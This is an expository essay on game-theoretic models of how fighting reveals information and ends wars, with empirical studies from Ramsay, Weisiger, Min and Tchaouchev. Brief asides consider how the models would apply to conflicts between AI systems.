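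In Fearon and Jin's model, learning directly from the fighting makes a war more likely to start, because weak rebels refuse the first few offers more often than they would if battles revealed nothing. But it makes a negotiated end more likely once fighting starts, and when offers are frequent, the longest possible war is at most half as long as it would be otherwise. Fearon and Jin admit that the intuition for this isn't completely clear, but suggest that a government gains bargaining power when weak rebels can't imitate strong ones without risking destruction.

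These results come from models that assume particular rules about who makes offers and when. In *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (2011), Fey and Ramsay look for results that don't depend on such rules. They too find that uncertainty about costs may be relatively harmless, while uncertainty about strength makes peace much harder to guarantee. Under fairly weak conditions, no bargaining procedure that leaves both sides free to reject an agreement can eliminate the risk of war.

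To avoid this failure, an AI system would have to keep a deal even after learning that it would have done better to fight. It would have to give up both renegotiating and returning to war, and convince its opponent that it had. The other solution is to remove the private information before bargaining begins. A government that could verify the rebels' strength would offer 14 or 40 at the start, depending on what it found, and have no reason to regret the offer.

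Giving a government more ability to commit, or reducing its uncertainty, may not always help to prevent war. In *Rational Quagmires*, Krainin, Thomas and Wiseman model a war in which the rebels weaken as they fight, and find that either change may make war more likely. Their government may also become more optimistic after early failures and fight on, whereas in Fearon's model the government becomes less optimistic each year that the rebels survive.

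### When waiting doesn't separate the types

A side may also be unsure how much its opponent wants to conquer it. Spaniel and Bils (2018), in *Slow to Learn*, show that when one side makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, this uncertainty is mathematically equivalent to uncertainty about who would win. The equivalence disappears if the two sides can bargain while they fight. Opponents then lose the same amount from delay however much they want conquest, so their responses to offers never fully reveal how much they want it.

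In the earlier example, one type lost 8 from a round of fighting and the other lost 4, so only the second would refuse an offer to wait for an expected improvement of 6. If both types lose 5, both would wait for an improvement of 6 and neither would wait for 4, so a refusal reveals little about which type A is facing. Spaniel and Bils conclude that such wars last longer and that nobody benefits from the extra fighting. They think this may help explain why wars over territory differ from other wars, and why civil wars differ from wars between states.

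If an AI system could show its opponent how much it valued conquest, in a form the opponent could check, its aims would no longer be hidden and the opponent wouldn't need screening to learn them. Showing this is probably harder than proving strength, because an opponent can count weapons or computer chips but has no comparably simple way to measure what a system wants. Binding promises wouldn't help, because the difficulty arises before there is any deal to keep.

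Screening also depends on when the sides can make offers. *Does the Principle of Convergence Really Hold?* (2011) examines rivals who can fight and bargain at any moment, instead of in fixed rounds. These rivals stand firm rather than make the rising offers that would reveal the other side's type. To avoid this, AI systems might agree on a timetable for offers before a dispute begins, but they would need a way to hold each other to it once fighting had started.

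## When information does not bring peace

The claim that fighting leads to peace by revealing information assumes that fighting reduces the sides' uncertainty about each other and that less uncertainty makes them more likely to settle. In *Learning to Fight*, Fey (2015) accepts that both assumptions hold in the very long run but shows that either can fail after a limited number of battles.

### Results that make a side less certain

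In an example from Fey, A would win a war with probability 0.8 against a weak B and 0.6 against a strong one, and is 75% sure that B is weak. The two sides fight a skirmish, which A has the same chance of winning as the war. If A loses, it is only 60% sure that B is weak. A's uncertainty, which Fey measures by the variance of its belief, rises from 0.1875 to 0.24 because 60% is closer to an even chance than 75%.

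A loses such a skirmish one time in four. The other three times it wins and becomes 80% sure that B is weak, which lowers the variance to 0.16. The average variance after the skirmish is therefore 0.18, slightly lower than before. A rational side can never expect news to increase this variance, so the premise that fighting reduces uncertainty can fail for particular results but not on average.

### Less uncertainty and a higher risk of war

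Fey focuses more on the premise that less uncertainty makes a settlement more likely. In his model, A makes a single demand, and B accepts it or fights. B knows A's true chance of winning, while A considers every chance from 0% to 100% equally likely. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and war would cost each side 10.

If A demands 90, B accepts only if A's true chance of winning is at least 80%, because B then expects no more than 20 − 10 = 10 from fighting. The risk of war is therefore 80%, yet no other demand would be better for A. If A demanded 89, it would give up one point to the 20% of possible opponents that would have accepted 90, an average loss of 0.2. Another 1% of possible opponents would also accept. Avoiding war with one of these gains A 20, the combined cost of fighting, so the average gain is also 0.2, which cancels the loss.

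The general rule uses *F*(*t*), the probability in A's mind that its chance of winning is below *t*, and *f*(*t*), the density of that belief at *t*. If B fights whenever A's chance is below *t*, A's best demand satisfies:

*f*(*t*) ÷ (1 − *F*(*t*)) = 1 ÷ (*c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>)

The left side compares the opponents that a small concession would win over with those that would have accepted without it.

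Now suppose the sides fight a skirmish before A makes its demand, and A again wins it as often as it would win the war. Either result makes A less uncertain, and the variance of its belief falls from 1/12 to 1/18. But the risk of war depends on who won:

| News | A's demand | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 80% |
| A loses the skirmish | 70 | 84% |
| A wins the skirmish | 92 | 67% |

After losing the skirmish, A cuts its demand by 20 points to 70, but war still becomes more likely. A would have to cut its demand to about 65 to keep the risk at 80%. It stops at 70 because B is now probably strong, and fewer possible opponents are weak enough for a further concession to win them over. At a demand of 65, conceding one more point would win over only 0.9% of possible opponents, compared with 1% before the skirmish, and A would still be giving that point away to the 20% that would have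 accepted anyway. After a victory, weak opponents are common and small concessions win over more of them, so A raises its demand by only two points.

A is equally likely to win or lose the skirmish, so the average risk of war afterwards is about 76%, which is still lower than before. By Fey's formulas, any single skirmish of this kind lowers the risk on average unless the two sides' combined costs of war exceed about 90% of the prize. Bad news raises the risk only if these costs are below a quarter of the prize, and then by at most six percentage points. If they are above three quarters, good news can raise the risk instead.

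Fey also proves that more skirmishes don't remove the problem. For any number of skirmishes, there are costs of war at which the results will almost certainly make war more likely. However, those costs may be very low, and when they are, A demands so much that the risk of war is close to 100% before any skirmish. For example, if war cost the two sides a combined 10, five defeats in a row would raise the risk from 90% to 95%. If costs are held fixed, the risk falls to zero as the number of skirmishes grows without limit.

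These results seem to conflict with a 2003 model by the political scientist William Reed, in which reducing A's uncertainty makes war less likely. Fey explains that Reed's model narrows A's belief without changing its average. A real battle usually shifts the average too, which leads A to change its demand.

Fey tries two more realistic versions. In the first, losing a skirmish also weakens the loser, and bad news can still raise the risk of war, though over a smaller range of costs. In the second, B can accept an offer before the skirmish but never does, so the result stays the same. But B loses nothing by refusing in this version, whereas in Slantchev's and Powell's models a refusal means another round of fighting. The second version therefore doesn't show whether screening would solve the problem.

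Fey suggests that information could come from spies, war games or observers sent to other countries' wars, as well as from battles. AI systems that learned about each other through a few unreliable tests would avoid the losses from skirmishes, but an unfavourable test result could still leave them more likely to fight.

### When a state learns its own strength in private

In Fey's model, B knows its own strength from the start. Real states often have to find out, and may do so in secret. Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa (2026), in *Learning When to Fight*, give the example of Russia's Zapad exercises in 1999, which were partly meant to help decide how aggressive Russian foreign policy should be. In their model, neither side knows B's strength at first. B can spend resources to learn it before A makes a single offer, and A can't tell whether B has done so.

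Suppose again that the prize is worth 100 and war costs each side 10. B's chance of winning is somewhere between 35% and 65%, with every value equally likely. If B doesn't learn its own strength, it expects 50 − 10 = 40 from war, so A offers 40 and B accepts without a fight.

But an offer of 40 also gives B the strongest reason to learn about its own strength. B is indifferent between accepting and fighting, so any news could decide its choice. That news is worth 3.75 under the formulas of Gibilisco and colleagues. If A expects B to be informed, it offers 45. B would accept 45 unless it turned out to be unusually strong, so learning is then worth only about 1.7.

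If learning costs less than 1.7, B always learns, and it fights whenever its chance of winning is above 55%. If learning costs more than 3.75, B never learns. In between, neither side can settle on a simple plan. If A expected B to learn, it would offer 45, and B wouldn't bother to learn. If A expected B not to learn, it would offer 40, and B would learn after all. B therefore learns some of the time, and A makes an offer between 40 and 45:

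| Cost of learning | How often B learns | A's offer | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.7 | Always | 45 | 33% |
| 2.8 | 91% | 42 | 39% |
| Just below 3.75 | 86% | Just above 40 | 43% |
| Above 3.75 | Never | 40 | 0% |

As learning becomes harder, B does less of it, which by itself would make war less likely. But A also makes B a worse offer, because B would stop learning altogether if it expected a generous one. The worse offer has the larger effect, so the risk of war is highest when learning is moderately hard.

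If B's strength is more uncertain, war can also start by accident. Suppose B's chance of winning is anywhere between 20% and 80%. A would then offer an informed B only 30, since it would have to give up too much to satisfy a stronger B. If A doesn't know whether B is informed, it sometimes makes the same offer. An uninformed B always refuses, because it expects 40 from war. If B had learned its strength, it would have found that it was weak enough to accept 30 one time in three, so private learning prevents some wars in this case.

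Gibilisco and colleagues assume that only B can learn and that it can't show A what it found. If A could see the results too, A would offer B exactly what B expected from war, and they would settle. An AI system that tested itself secretly, using few resources, would be in the first row of the table, where the risk of war is 33%, even though there would be no war if neither side could learn anything. To avoid that risk, it would need to share the results in a form its opponent could check.

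### Wars that outlast the uncertainty

Some wars go on long after the sides have had time to learn about each other. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) notes that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. He cites Fearon's observation that after a few years of insurgency, each side usually has an accurate picture of the other's strength, tactics and resolve.

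Learning can also convince a state that it should fight. In the standard informational models, a fully informed state always prefers to concede enough to satisfy its opponent, however much that takes, because a deal avoids the losses of war. Powell thinks these models give a strange account of Britain in the 1930s. After Germany annexed Austria in 1938, British officials were unsure how far Hitler meant to go, and they made larger and larger concessions in the hope of satisfying him. When he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in 1939, they became more confident that they knew what he wanted. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really wanted land in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him".

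Britain's remaining uncertainty therefore did not prevent a deal. Powell concedes that Germany may have been uncertain about Britain, which had backed down over Czechoslovakia and might have done so again over Poland. But he finds it much harder to attribute Germany's plans for an all-out air offensive and invasion in the summer of 1940 to such uncertainty.

Powell's alternative explanation is the commitment problem, which can arise when a concession such as territory makes the opponent stronger. He adds that informed states might also fight because one war to remove a threat may be cheaper than paying forever for an army large enough to deter an attack.

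### How destruction can make a deal hold

If a war began because neither side could trust a deal, it isn't obvious why they could trust one later. The war could end without a deal if one side were destroyed, but Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, find that 67 of 104 interstate wars between 1816 and 1991 ended without total military victory. They build a model in which both sides know everything from the start, fight anyway, and then make peace.

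In the main example, each side starts with 30 units of resources and they dispute a prize worth 12, so there are 72 units in all. Each side loses one unit in every battle, and there is an 18% chance that one of them collapses and the other takes everything left. Both are equally likely to collapse if both fight, but if one attacks while the other keeps the peace, only the side under attack can collapse. Nobody enforces deals, and either side can use what it gains from a deal to attack the other.

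Suppose A and B have fought 11 battles and 50 units remain. An equal split would give each side 25. If A accepts the split and then attacks by surprise, it has an 18% chance of taking the 48 units left after the battle. If the attack fails, the sides will make peace before the next battle, with 24 each. A can therefore expect 0.18 × 48 + 0.82 × 24 = 28.3 units from attacking. This is more than 25, so B can't trust A to keep to the split, and they fight a twelfth battle.

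Now 48 units remain and an equal split gives each side 24. If a surprise attack fails this time, the sides won't find another deal that holds until they have fought six more battles, so the rest of the war is worth only 19.14 to each. A can expect 0.18 × 46 + 0.82 × 19.14 = 23.97 from attacking, which is just below 24, so for the first time both sides prefer to keep the peace.

Fighting makes this settlement possible by destroying much of what a surprise attack could win. The attack before the twelfth battle was tempting because both sides knew they would make peace soon afterward. If they could have credibly threatened to fight to the end, they could have made peace after only five battles. But once an attack had failed, neither would carry out such a threat, because both would do better to settle. Richer opponents fight longer. If each side had started with only 25 units, they would have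 made peace after seven battles.

Even when the two sides settle, each ends with 24 units, less than the original 30 it could have kept by handing over the whole prize at the start. Most of these wars don't reach a settlement, because each battle carries an 18% chance of a collapse and both sides survive all 12 only about 9% of the time. The example shows that destruction can make a deal hold, but it doesn't explain why most interstate wars end without total victory.

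Fearon objects that an earlier version of the model makes strong assumptions about how wars are fought, and that it can't explain wars in which learning seems to have helped the sides settle. Still, the model shows that knowledge alone may not bring peace. Two AI systems that could verify everything about each other would still fight these battles if a surprise attack were this profitable. To avoid fighting, they would have to make surprise attacks harder or less rewarding.

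### Standing firm while learning

*Does the Principle of Convergence Really Hold?*, an article in the *British Journal of Political Science*, describes rivals who refuse to give in even as they learn about each other. It attributes this to the timing of offers. When the sides take turns making offers, refusing one means waiting a fixed time for the next and bearing further losses, which gives a weaker side a reason to accept early. When they can make or accept an offer at any moment, a side can always hold out a little longer in case the other gives in.

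Rivals who choose their own timing hold out until they have fought much of the war, even though they become less uncertain as time passes. Making the turns very short doesn't have the same effect, because each side would still have to wait for its next turn. The model is evidence against the idea that rivals always learn through steadily improving offers, but it leaves out uncertainty about military capabilities, so it doesn't test what rivals could learn about each other's strength from battle results.

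### Telling the two kinds of war apart

An observer can look first at what the sides offer each other. In the screening models, a side that is learning makes better offers as its opponent holds out. In a war over commitment, a side may make no serious offers because it doesn't trust the other to keep a deal. Fearon's example is the Allies in the Second World War, who demanded unconditional surrender from January 1943, largely because they didn't believe a deal with Hitler could be enforced.

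But a lack of offers isn't conclusive, because sides that are learning may also avoid serious offers due to the ratchet effect or the freedom to choose when to bargain. A side that rejects every deal that would leave the enemy's government or army in place probably fears what the enemy would do later, while one that objects only to the terms of a deal may still be learning.

Changes in a side's war aims can also help distinguish a commitment problem from uncertainty about strength. A side that is learning about strength should usually ask for less after a defeat and more after a victory. *Information, Commitment, and War* (Wolford, Reiter and Carrubba, 2011) models wars that involve both private information and shifting power. In the model, a side's aims grow as it becomes more confident that its opponent will later be unacceptably strong. Larger demands without better battlefield results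 therefore suggest a commitment problem.

If uncertainty is the only obstacle, a settlement should get closer as the two sides learn from fighting. But when power is also shifting, Wolford and colleagues find that a settlement can become less likely the longer the war lasts, and that resolving uncertainty can keep the war going. They also find that the patterns expected of a war caused only by uncertainty, or only by a commitment problem, should appear only when the other problem is absent. Many real wars probably involve both problems, so an observer may see signs of each.

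The way a war ends is another clue to its cause. Fearon expects a war caused only by a commitment problem to end in military defeat, or when something from outside, such as a third party's intervention, makes a deal enforceable. A war caused by a lack of information should end in a settlement based on what the sides have learned about strength or resolve. But the sides in Leventoğlu and Slantchev's model also negotiate a settlement, without having learned anything. Telling such cases apart would require finding out whether the last battles changed the sides' estimates or mainly destroyed what they could have used or won in another attack.

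The most direct evidence that something other than missing information prolonged a war would be the two sides' private forecasts. If these were close enough that both sides would have preferred some deal to fighting, and each side knew the other's costs, something else must have kept them fighting. Historians can sometimes find such forecasts in archives, usually long after the war. AI systems might record their forecasts during a conflict, but an opponent or mediator would need access to the records and a way to check that they were honest.

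## Evidence from human wars

Researchers rarely have both sides' private forecasts, so they usually test the informational account by looking at when wars end. If the two sides learn from battles who would win, a war should become more likely to end as the fighting goes on. A settlement should also come sooner after a clear run of victories or a result that neither side expected.

### Battle days and the chance of peace

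Ramsay (2008), in *Settling It on the Field*, tested these predictions on 379 battles from a US Army data set. The battles came from twentieth-century wars, from the Russo-Japanese War of 1904 to Israel's war in Lebanon in 1982. He split wars between coalitions into pairs of enemies, 35 in all, and recorded whether each battle was the last between that pair, which was true of about one in 11.

Ramsay measured how much two enemies could have learned by adding up the days they had spent in battle. The theories he was comparing predict different relationships between battle days and the chance that a war will end, so he let the data determine the shape of the curve instead of assuming a straight line. The chance rose over roughly the first 30 to 40 battle days, then fell for a long stretch. After 250 to 300 battle days, it was lower than at the first battle. Finally it rose steeply, probably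 because one side was exhausted.

If the sides had been steadily learning who would win, the chance of peace should have kept rising. Ramsay thinks the fall in that chance fits the sides learning about each other's resolve instead. Some states bluff in a crisis and end up in a war they didn't want when the opponent calls their bluff, so they have good reason to get out early. The wars that remain are between enemies who would have fought even if they had known everything about each other, and these are less likely to end. Across many wars, this screening would make the chance of peace fall as fighting continues.

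The curve can fall even if no single war becomes harder to end. Suppose 100 wars begin in the same month. In 60 of them, one side was bluffing, and each of these wars has a 30% chance of ending in any month. The other 40 are between resolved enemies, and each has a 5% chance. In the first month, 20 of the 100 wars end. By the twelfth month, only about 24 are left, nearly all between resolved enemies, and their average chance of ending that month is 6%.

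The same sorting would occur if disagreements about strength caused the short wars and commitment problems caused the long ones. Battles could then settle the short wars as Wagner and Slantchev describe, and the curve would still fall. Ramsay's result is evidence against the idea that learning about strength explains how long all wars last, but it doesn't rule out such learning in the short ones.

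Ramsay reduced this problem by giving every war and every decade its own baseline, so that each war was compared mainly with itself. The curve kept its shape but became less certain. If battle days made no difference, chance alone would produce a pattern this strong about 11% of the time, which is above the usual 5% limit. Leaving out the Second World War or the Arab-Israeli wars changed the curve very little.

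Surprising battle results had no clear effect on whether a war ended. Ramsay measured surprise by how far the sides' relative losses in a battle differed from those in their earlier battles. In his main model, the chance that the war would end was about 8% after an ordinary result and 25% after the most extreme surprises, but the effect was not statistically significant. It became significant when he also included each side's rate of loss in the latest battle. Ramsay suggests that leaders may attribute a single odd result to luck.

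Wars were also more likely to end when the side that started them was losing more battles than it won. Ramsay thinks states that start wars may be testing the enemy's strength, and that victories encourage them to continue. He also found that the chance of peace peaked when the two sides had equal military resources, which fits Slantchev's argument that evenly matched enemies can settle without waiting for one side to gain an advantage. But this peak disappeared when he gave each war its own baseline chance of peace.

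### What battle days and battle deaths measure

Ramsay chose battle days because battles vary so much in length, from about 20 minutes to 130 days in his data. But a day of fighting doesn't always provide the same amount of information. Twenty evenly split battles would teach the observer in the earlier 60–40 example nothing about which army was better. One week of lopsided fighting could reveal far more than months of inconclusive fighting.

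The underlying data also leave out naval battles, so the Russo-Japanese War ends at Mukden in March 1905 instead of at Tsushima in May. Most of the wars involve Western powers or Israel. The fighting between Britain and Japan in Malaya in 1941 counts as a complete war with one battle. Ramsay recoded several doubtful endings like this one and got the same results, but he couldn't add wars the data leave out.

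Weisiger (2016), in *Learning from the Battlefield*, used battle deaths instead, estimating when each country suffered its losses in every interstate war in the Correlates of War project's standard catalogue, which begins in 1816. He found that settlement was more likely after more extensive fighting, and that countries were more likely to make concessions when their battlefield results had worsened. Short spikes in intensity did not promote settlement.

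These findings are stronger evidence than Ramsay's that leaders learn about strength from fighting. They also suggest that leaders respond more to accumulated evidence than to a sudden shock. But accumulated deaths are an ambiguous measure, because a country that makes concessions after years of losses may have learned that it will lose, or it may have too few troops left to continue. Such studies might also disagree because a battle can reduce a side's uncertainty and still make it more likely to fight on, as in Fey's model.

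Weisiger also found that a country's leader affects whether it acts on bad news. New leaders with no political ties to the leader who began the war were more likely to take power when the war was going badly, and more likely to end it. The pattern was strongest in autocracies. A government may revise its forecast partly by changing leaders. However, because these leaders tend to take power when their country is losing, some of the wars they ended might have ended soon anyway.

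### Battlefield trends and peace talks

Min's *Words of War* (2025) tracks fighting and negotiation day by day in 92 interstate wars between 1823 and 2003. Neither Ramsay nor Weisiger followed the day-to-day connection between the two. Min's data cover 36,834 days of war, 1,708 battles and 189 rounds of talks. He defines a battle as a clash over a particular objective, such as a hill, fort or city, so his battles correspond fairly closely to the forts in Slantchev's model. He measures fighting by battles rather than deaths partly because death counts can be unreliable. Estimates of deaths in the 1945 battle of Manila, for example, range from 100,000 to 500,000.

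To measure the recent trend, Min takes the battles that ended in the previous 60 days and subtracts one side's victories from the other's. If one side won five and the other won two, the imbalance is three. He then estimates how much each additional point of imbalance multiplies the daily chance that talks will start, or that talks already under way will end the war. Statisticians call this multiplier a hazard ratio, and a value of 1 means no effect. The brackets in this table give 95% confidence intervals:

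| | Wars before the end of 1945 | Wars after 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of war-days with talks | 11% | 28% |
| Hazard ratio for starting talks | 1.15 (1.07–1.24) | 1.09 (0.88–1.35) |
| Hazard ratio for talks ending the war | 1.27 (1.11–1.45) | 2.22 (1.18–4.16) |

Before 1945, an imbalance of three made talks about 1.5 times as likely to start on a given day as an imbalance of zero. It also doubled the chance that talks under way would end the war. After 1945, talks became much more common, and the battlefield trend no longer had a clear effect on when they started. Talks were still more likely to end the war when one side was clearly winning. The estimate of this effect is larger than for the earlier period, but it is so imprecise that the two periods may not differ.

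Min attributes the change to outside pressure. The United Nations and a growing profession of mediators made it easier to get enemies to negotiate, whether or not they wanted to settle. The warring sides themselves arranged 77% of the rounds of talks before 1945, but outsiders were responsible for 67% after 1945. Over the whole period, 34% of the rounds that the warring sides arranged ended the war, compared with 14% of those that outsiders pressed on them.

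By Min's counts, only about one in four rounds of talks brought peace. The number of failed rounds varies slightly between chapters, from 137 to 143. If refusing to talk annoys powerful outsiders, a side that intends to keep fighting has good reason to attend, so its enemy learns little from its presence. A request for talks is more informative when making it is risky, for instance because it might look like weakness.

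Talks arranged by outsiders could also fail more often because mediators choose the hardest wars. Min checked this with records of 151 diplomatic interventions in wars after 1945. If mediators were drawn to stubborn conflicts, they should have arrived late, but half of the interventions took place in the first third of the war. This only partly rules out the explanation, since some wars look hopeless from the beginning.

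Min also compares the Greco-Turkish War of 1897 with the war in Cyprus in 1974. In 1897, when there was little outside pressure, Greece and the Ottoman Empire didn't negotiate until the Ottomans were clearly winning. In 1974, outsiders kept the sides talking, but the talks achieved little until Turkey had made large territorial gains.

### Trends, deadlocks and lost ground

Min's measure can't distinguish a quiet front from a deadlock. The imbalance is zero both when no battle has ended for 60 days and when each side has won five battles in that time. According to the principle of convergence, such a deadlock could help to end a war. Min's results are good evidence that a clear trend helps talks succeed, but they don't show that peace requires one.

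When there is a clear trend, the side that has won most of the recent battles has usually also taken forts and cities, so it is closer to outright victory. In Slantchev's model, this changes the terms both sides will accept even without any learning. Min's hazard ratios don't separate this effect from the effect of learning.

The imbalance over the whole war had no clear effect on talks. Either leaders pay too much attention to recent events, or armies change enough during a war that old results become a poor guide to later ones, and Min's data can't be used to tell which is right.

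The data also give every battle equal weight, and the two world wars account for about 47% of the battles. Germany's capture of Kiev in 1941 counts as one German victory, the same as the capture of a small fort. It was one of the worst Soviet defeats of the war, but it also delayed the German advance on Moscow. The Vietnam War contributes only 50 battles in a dozen years, perhaps because guerrilla fighting is hard to divide into battles.

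### How failed talks change the fighting

In models like Slantchev's and Powell's, refusing an offer doesn't change either side's chance of winning the next battle. Min tested whether this holds in real wars by comparing the fighting in the 60 days before each failed round of negotiations with the fighting in the 60 days after. The fighting tended to shift in favor of the side that had not started the war. The shift averaged only about a quarter of a victory on his 60-day measure, but it was larger after the first failed round.

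Min argues that a country under attack can use talks to gain time. About 30% fewer battles were in progress during negotiations, which gave the defending country a chance to mobilise more troops. Armies often recover from a bad start without any talks, so he repeated the analysis with imaginary negotiations placed at random in the same wars, and found no comparable shift in the fighting. This makes coincidence a less likely explanation, although governments don't choose the timing of real talks at random.

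If Min is right, battles give evidence about a level of strength that the two sides can change during the war. An army that wins several battles, negotiates and then starts losing may have judged the enemy's strength correctly before the talks. It also has a reason to refuse negotiations whatever the terms, because talks could give the enemy time to grow stronger.

Min compared each side's share of battles won with its share of an index of national resources. The gap between the two narrowed slightly after failed talks, but on the last day of a war it still averaged 32 percentage points, as if a side with half the resources had won 82% of the battles. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because a side with 60% of the resources could easily win far more than 60% of the battles. Even so, AI systems that tried to settle a dispute by counting each other's computer chips might predict the winner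 poorly.

### Long wars and untrustworthy enemies

*Logics of War* (Weisiger, 2013) reports that the median interstate war lasts about four months and that 72% of wars end within a year. These short wars account for about 5% of battle deaths over the past two centuries, while the 10% of wars that were both long and intense account for 86%.

Weisiger finds that wars over commitment problems are unusually long and deadly. These include preventive wars, in which a declining state attacks to stop a rival from becoming stronger. He argues that wars over differing expectations stay limited in length or intensity, because events soon show at least one side that it was too optimistic. In 1866, for example, Prussia and Austria fought over who would dominate Germany, and the battle of Königgrätz decided the matter within weeks. If Weisiger is right, learning from battle could explain how most wars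 end but not most of the deaths. However, researchers making any such comparison already know how each war turned out when they classify its cause, so a long war that ended in total defeat may look more like a commitment problem than it did at the time.

Fighting can also convince a side that peace is impossible. Weisiger describes states that attack because they expect a rival to threaten them later. The rival, which may have had no plans to do so, regards the stated fears as an excuse and concludes that the attacker is aggressive by nature. It then believes it must fight to the end, and refuses any deal that would leave the attacker's government in power.

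Dan Reiter's *How Wars End* (2009) uses historical records to study what leaders believed when they made more than twenty decisions about whether to seek peace. The wars include the American Civil War, both world wars and the Korean War. Reiter found that defeats didn't reliably lead governments to ask for less. In July 1862, soon after the Union's campaign against Richmond had failed, Abraham Lincoln decided to free the slaves in rebel territory, which made a compromise peace much harder. Britain refused to seek terms after France fell in 1940. Reiter attributes many of these choices to leaders' doubts that the enemy would keep a settlement. His method comes closer to the private forecasts that the theory is about, but a small number of famous wars can't show how common such doubts are.

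The war in Ukraine is too recent for any of these data sets, and writers have mostly applied the theories to it without testing them statistically. A 2025 article in Small Wars Journal uses the political scientist Hein Goemans's theory that war aims change with battlefield results. Aims do not always change in the direction that learning about strength would predict. Russia declared the annexation of four Ukrainian regions in September 2022, weeks after Ukraine had retaken most of the Kharkiv region. If the Russian government had learned only that its army was weaker than it thought, it should have demanded less.

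*Why Ukraine Shouldn't Negotiate with Putin* (2025), in the *Journal of Democracy*, uses bargaining models to predict that peace talks would probably fail and that the battlefield would decide the war. The United States tried to broker a peace between March and May 2025. According to Strachan (2026), in *How do wars end*, the two sides couldn't agree whether to negotiate a full settlement immediately, as Russia wanted, or begin with a ceasefire, as Ukraine wanted. The failure fits Min's finding that talks under outside pressure seldom succeed. It would also fit a commitment problem, and one war can't show which explanation is better.

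Strachan, a military historian, doubts that battles settle much. He argues that battles have rarely ended wars, and that since the eighteenth century the outcome has depended increasingly on which side's economy and society wear out first. Such exhaustion could explain the final rise in Ramsay's curve and Weisiger's finding about accumulated fighting, even if neither side learned anything about the other's strength.

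### Learning from someone else's siege

In all these wars, the fighting that informed the two sides also killed soldiers, took territory and used up resources, so it is hard to separate the effect of the information from the effect of the losses. *Learning When to Fight: Technological Diffusion and Frequency of Conflict in Medieval Europe* (Tchaouchev, 2025) avoids much of this problem by studying people who heard about a siege far away.

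By the early 1440s, European gunsmiths could make cannons that broke down castle walls, but many commanders still thought good walls were safe. A besieger who believed in the new guns and a defender who didn't could both expect to win. In 1453 the Ottomans took Constantinople after a 53-day siege, using as many as 70 cannons against some of the strongest fortifications in Europe. Their guns were no more advanced than western Europe's, but they used them better, for example by firing several at the same point. Detailed accounts spread slowly, and the first Greek refugees didn't reach England until two years later.

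If disagreements about cannons caused sieges, places that heard the news sooner should have had fewer sieges in the following years. Tchaouchev collected records of 357 sieges in western and central Europe between 1443 and 1463, and used the cost of travel from Constantinople to estimate when the news reached each Catholic diocese. He then compared the change in the number of sieges after 1453 between nearer and more distant dioceses, which removes the effect of any permanent differences between them.

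In his fullest model, dioceses that were closer by one standard deviation of travel cost had 94% fewer sieges a year over the next five years, or about 0.9 fewer per diocese over the whole period. His simplest model implies about a 53% reduction, so the size of the effect depends heavily on what else the model includes. The difference between near and distant places faded after 1458, as we would expect if everyone had heard the news by then.

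Accounts of later sieges suggest how this could have happened. At Bamburgh Castle in 1464, the besiegers displayed their cannons and threatened to execute members of the garrison if the besiegers had to damage the walls. After the guns fired together and sent stones flying into the sea, the defenders surrendered.

States near Constantinople were also near the Ottoman army, so they might have stopped fighting each other to prepare for an invasion. Tchaouchev finds little sign of this, and several attempts to organise a joint crusade collapsed. A more serious concern is that siege trends in near and distant dioceses may already have differed before 1453. His year-by-year estimates mostly show no such difference, but a graph of the averages suggests there might have been one.

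The news gave attackers and defenders a shared forecast, and it also showed that attackers with cannons had a large advantage. Either effect, or both, may have prevented sieges. If the walls would fall in a day, it no longer mattered how much food the defenders had secretly stored. Tchaouchev's results can't separate the effect of agreement from the effect of a more one-sided contest. They also concern whether sieges began, so they are evidence that information can prevent fighting, not that it shortens wars already under way.

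AI systems might likewise learn from a conflict or public test they took no part in. The lesson of Constantinople was useful elsewhere because other armies could obtain similar cannons and copy the Ottomans' tactics. But a contest between two AI systems might reveal much less about a third with different abilities, especially if its developers had kept them secret.

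## Limited force as a signal during a conflict

The besiegers at Bamburgh showed the garrison their cannons before using them in earnest. States sometimes similarly use a little force to convince an enemy that it would do badly in a larger fight. Such demonstrative force is meant to show capability or resolve, not to win outright. In a limited war, at least one side deliberately holds back weapons, or spares targets or territory that it could attack.

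Suppose A fires one missile at an empty runway in B's territory. If the missile gets through, B learns something about A's capability. A also risks retaliation by firing, which may tell B something about A's resolve. The missile could stray into a barracks, or a nervous commander could take it for the start of an invasion, so the strike raises the risk of a war that neither government wants. Other limited actions may have only some of these effects. Moving troops to a tense border reveals little about how well they fight, but it makes an accident more likely.

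### Schelling on the risk of a larger war

Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966) is the classic account of how states use this risk. A nuclear power cannot credibly threaten to start a war that would destroy both itself and its opponent, but it can do something that makes such a war slightly more likely, as a person in a small boat can rock it without wanting to capsize it. Schelling thought that a main consequence of limited war, and perhaps its purpose, is "to raise the risk of larger war".

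If a step carries a 2% chance of a catastrophe in which each side would lose 1,000, the expected loss for each is 20. A side that would lose 30 by backing down will accept that risk, while a side that would lose only 10 will give way. Such a contest can reveal which side is more resolved, but not which has the better army. Although the small Western garrison in Berlin couldn't have stopped a Soviet attack, it was useful because attacking it would probably have drawn the United States into the war.

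### How much force to use

Military strength plays almost no part in contests of this kind. Powell adds it in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015). In his model, a challenger decides how much force to use, and the defender can then raise the risk that the limited war becomes nuclear. More force improves the challenger's chance of winning the limited war but also brings more risk of nuclear war, so the challenger has to balance the two.

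Suppose A values the prize at 100 and a nuclear war at −1,000. With a small force, A has a 40% chance of winning and a 1% risk of nuclear war, so its expected payoff is 0.99 × 40 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 29.6. With a large force, A has a 70% chance of winning but a 5% risk of nuclear war, so its expected payoff is only 16.5. A therefore prefers the small force. If the large force carried only a 2% risk, its expected payoff would be 48.6, and A would use it instead.

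Powell finds that when risk rises more steeply with the force used, intense conflict becomes less likely but low-level conflict becomes more likely. Strategists call this the stability–instability paradox.

His main result is that a challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to have the greater resolve. In the example with the 5% risk, suppose an irresolute B would fight a small force but give way to a large one, while a resolute B would fight either. If A thinks the two types are equally likely, it expects the large force to be worth about 58 and uses it. If A is 90% sure that B is resolute, it expects the large force to be worth only about 25, so it uses the small one. A may therefore use a small force because it thinks B is resolute, rather than because A itself lacks resolve.

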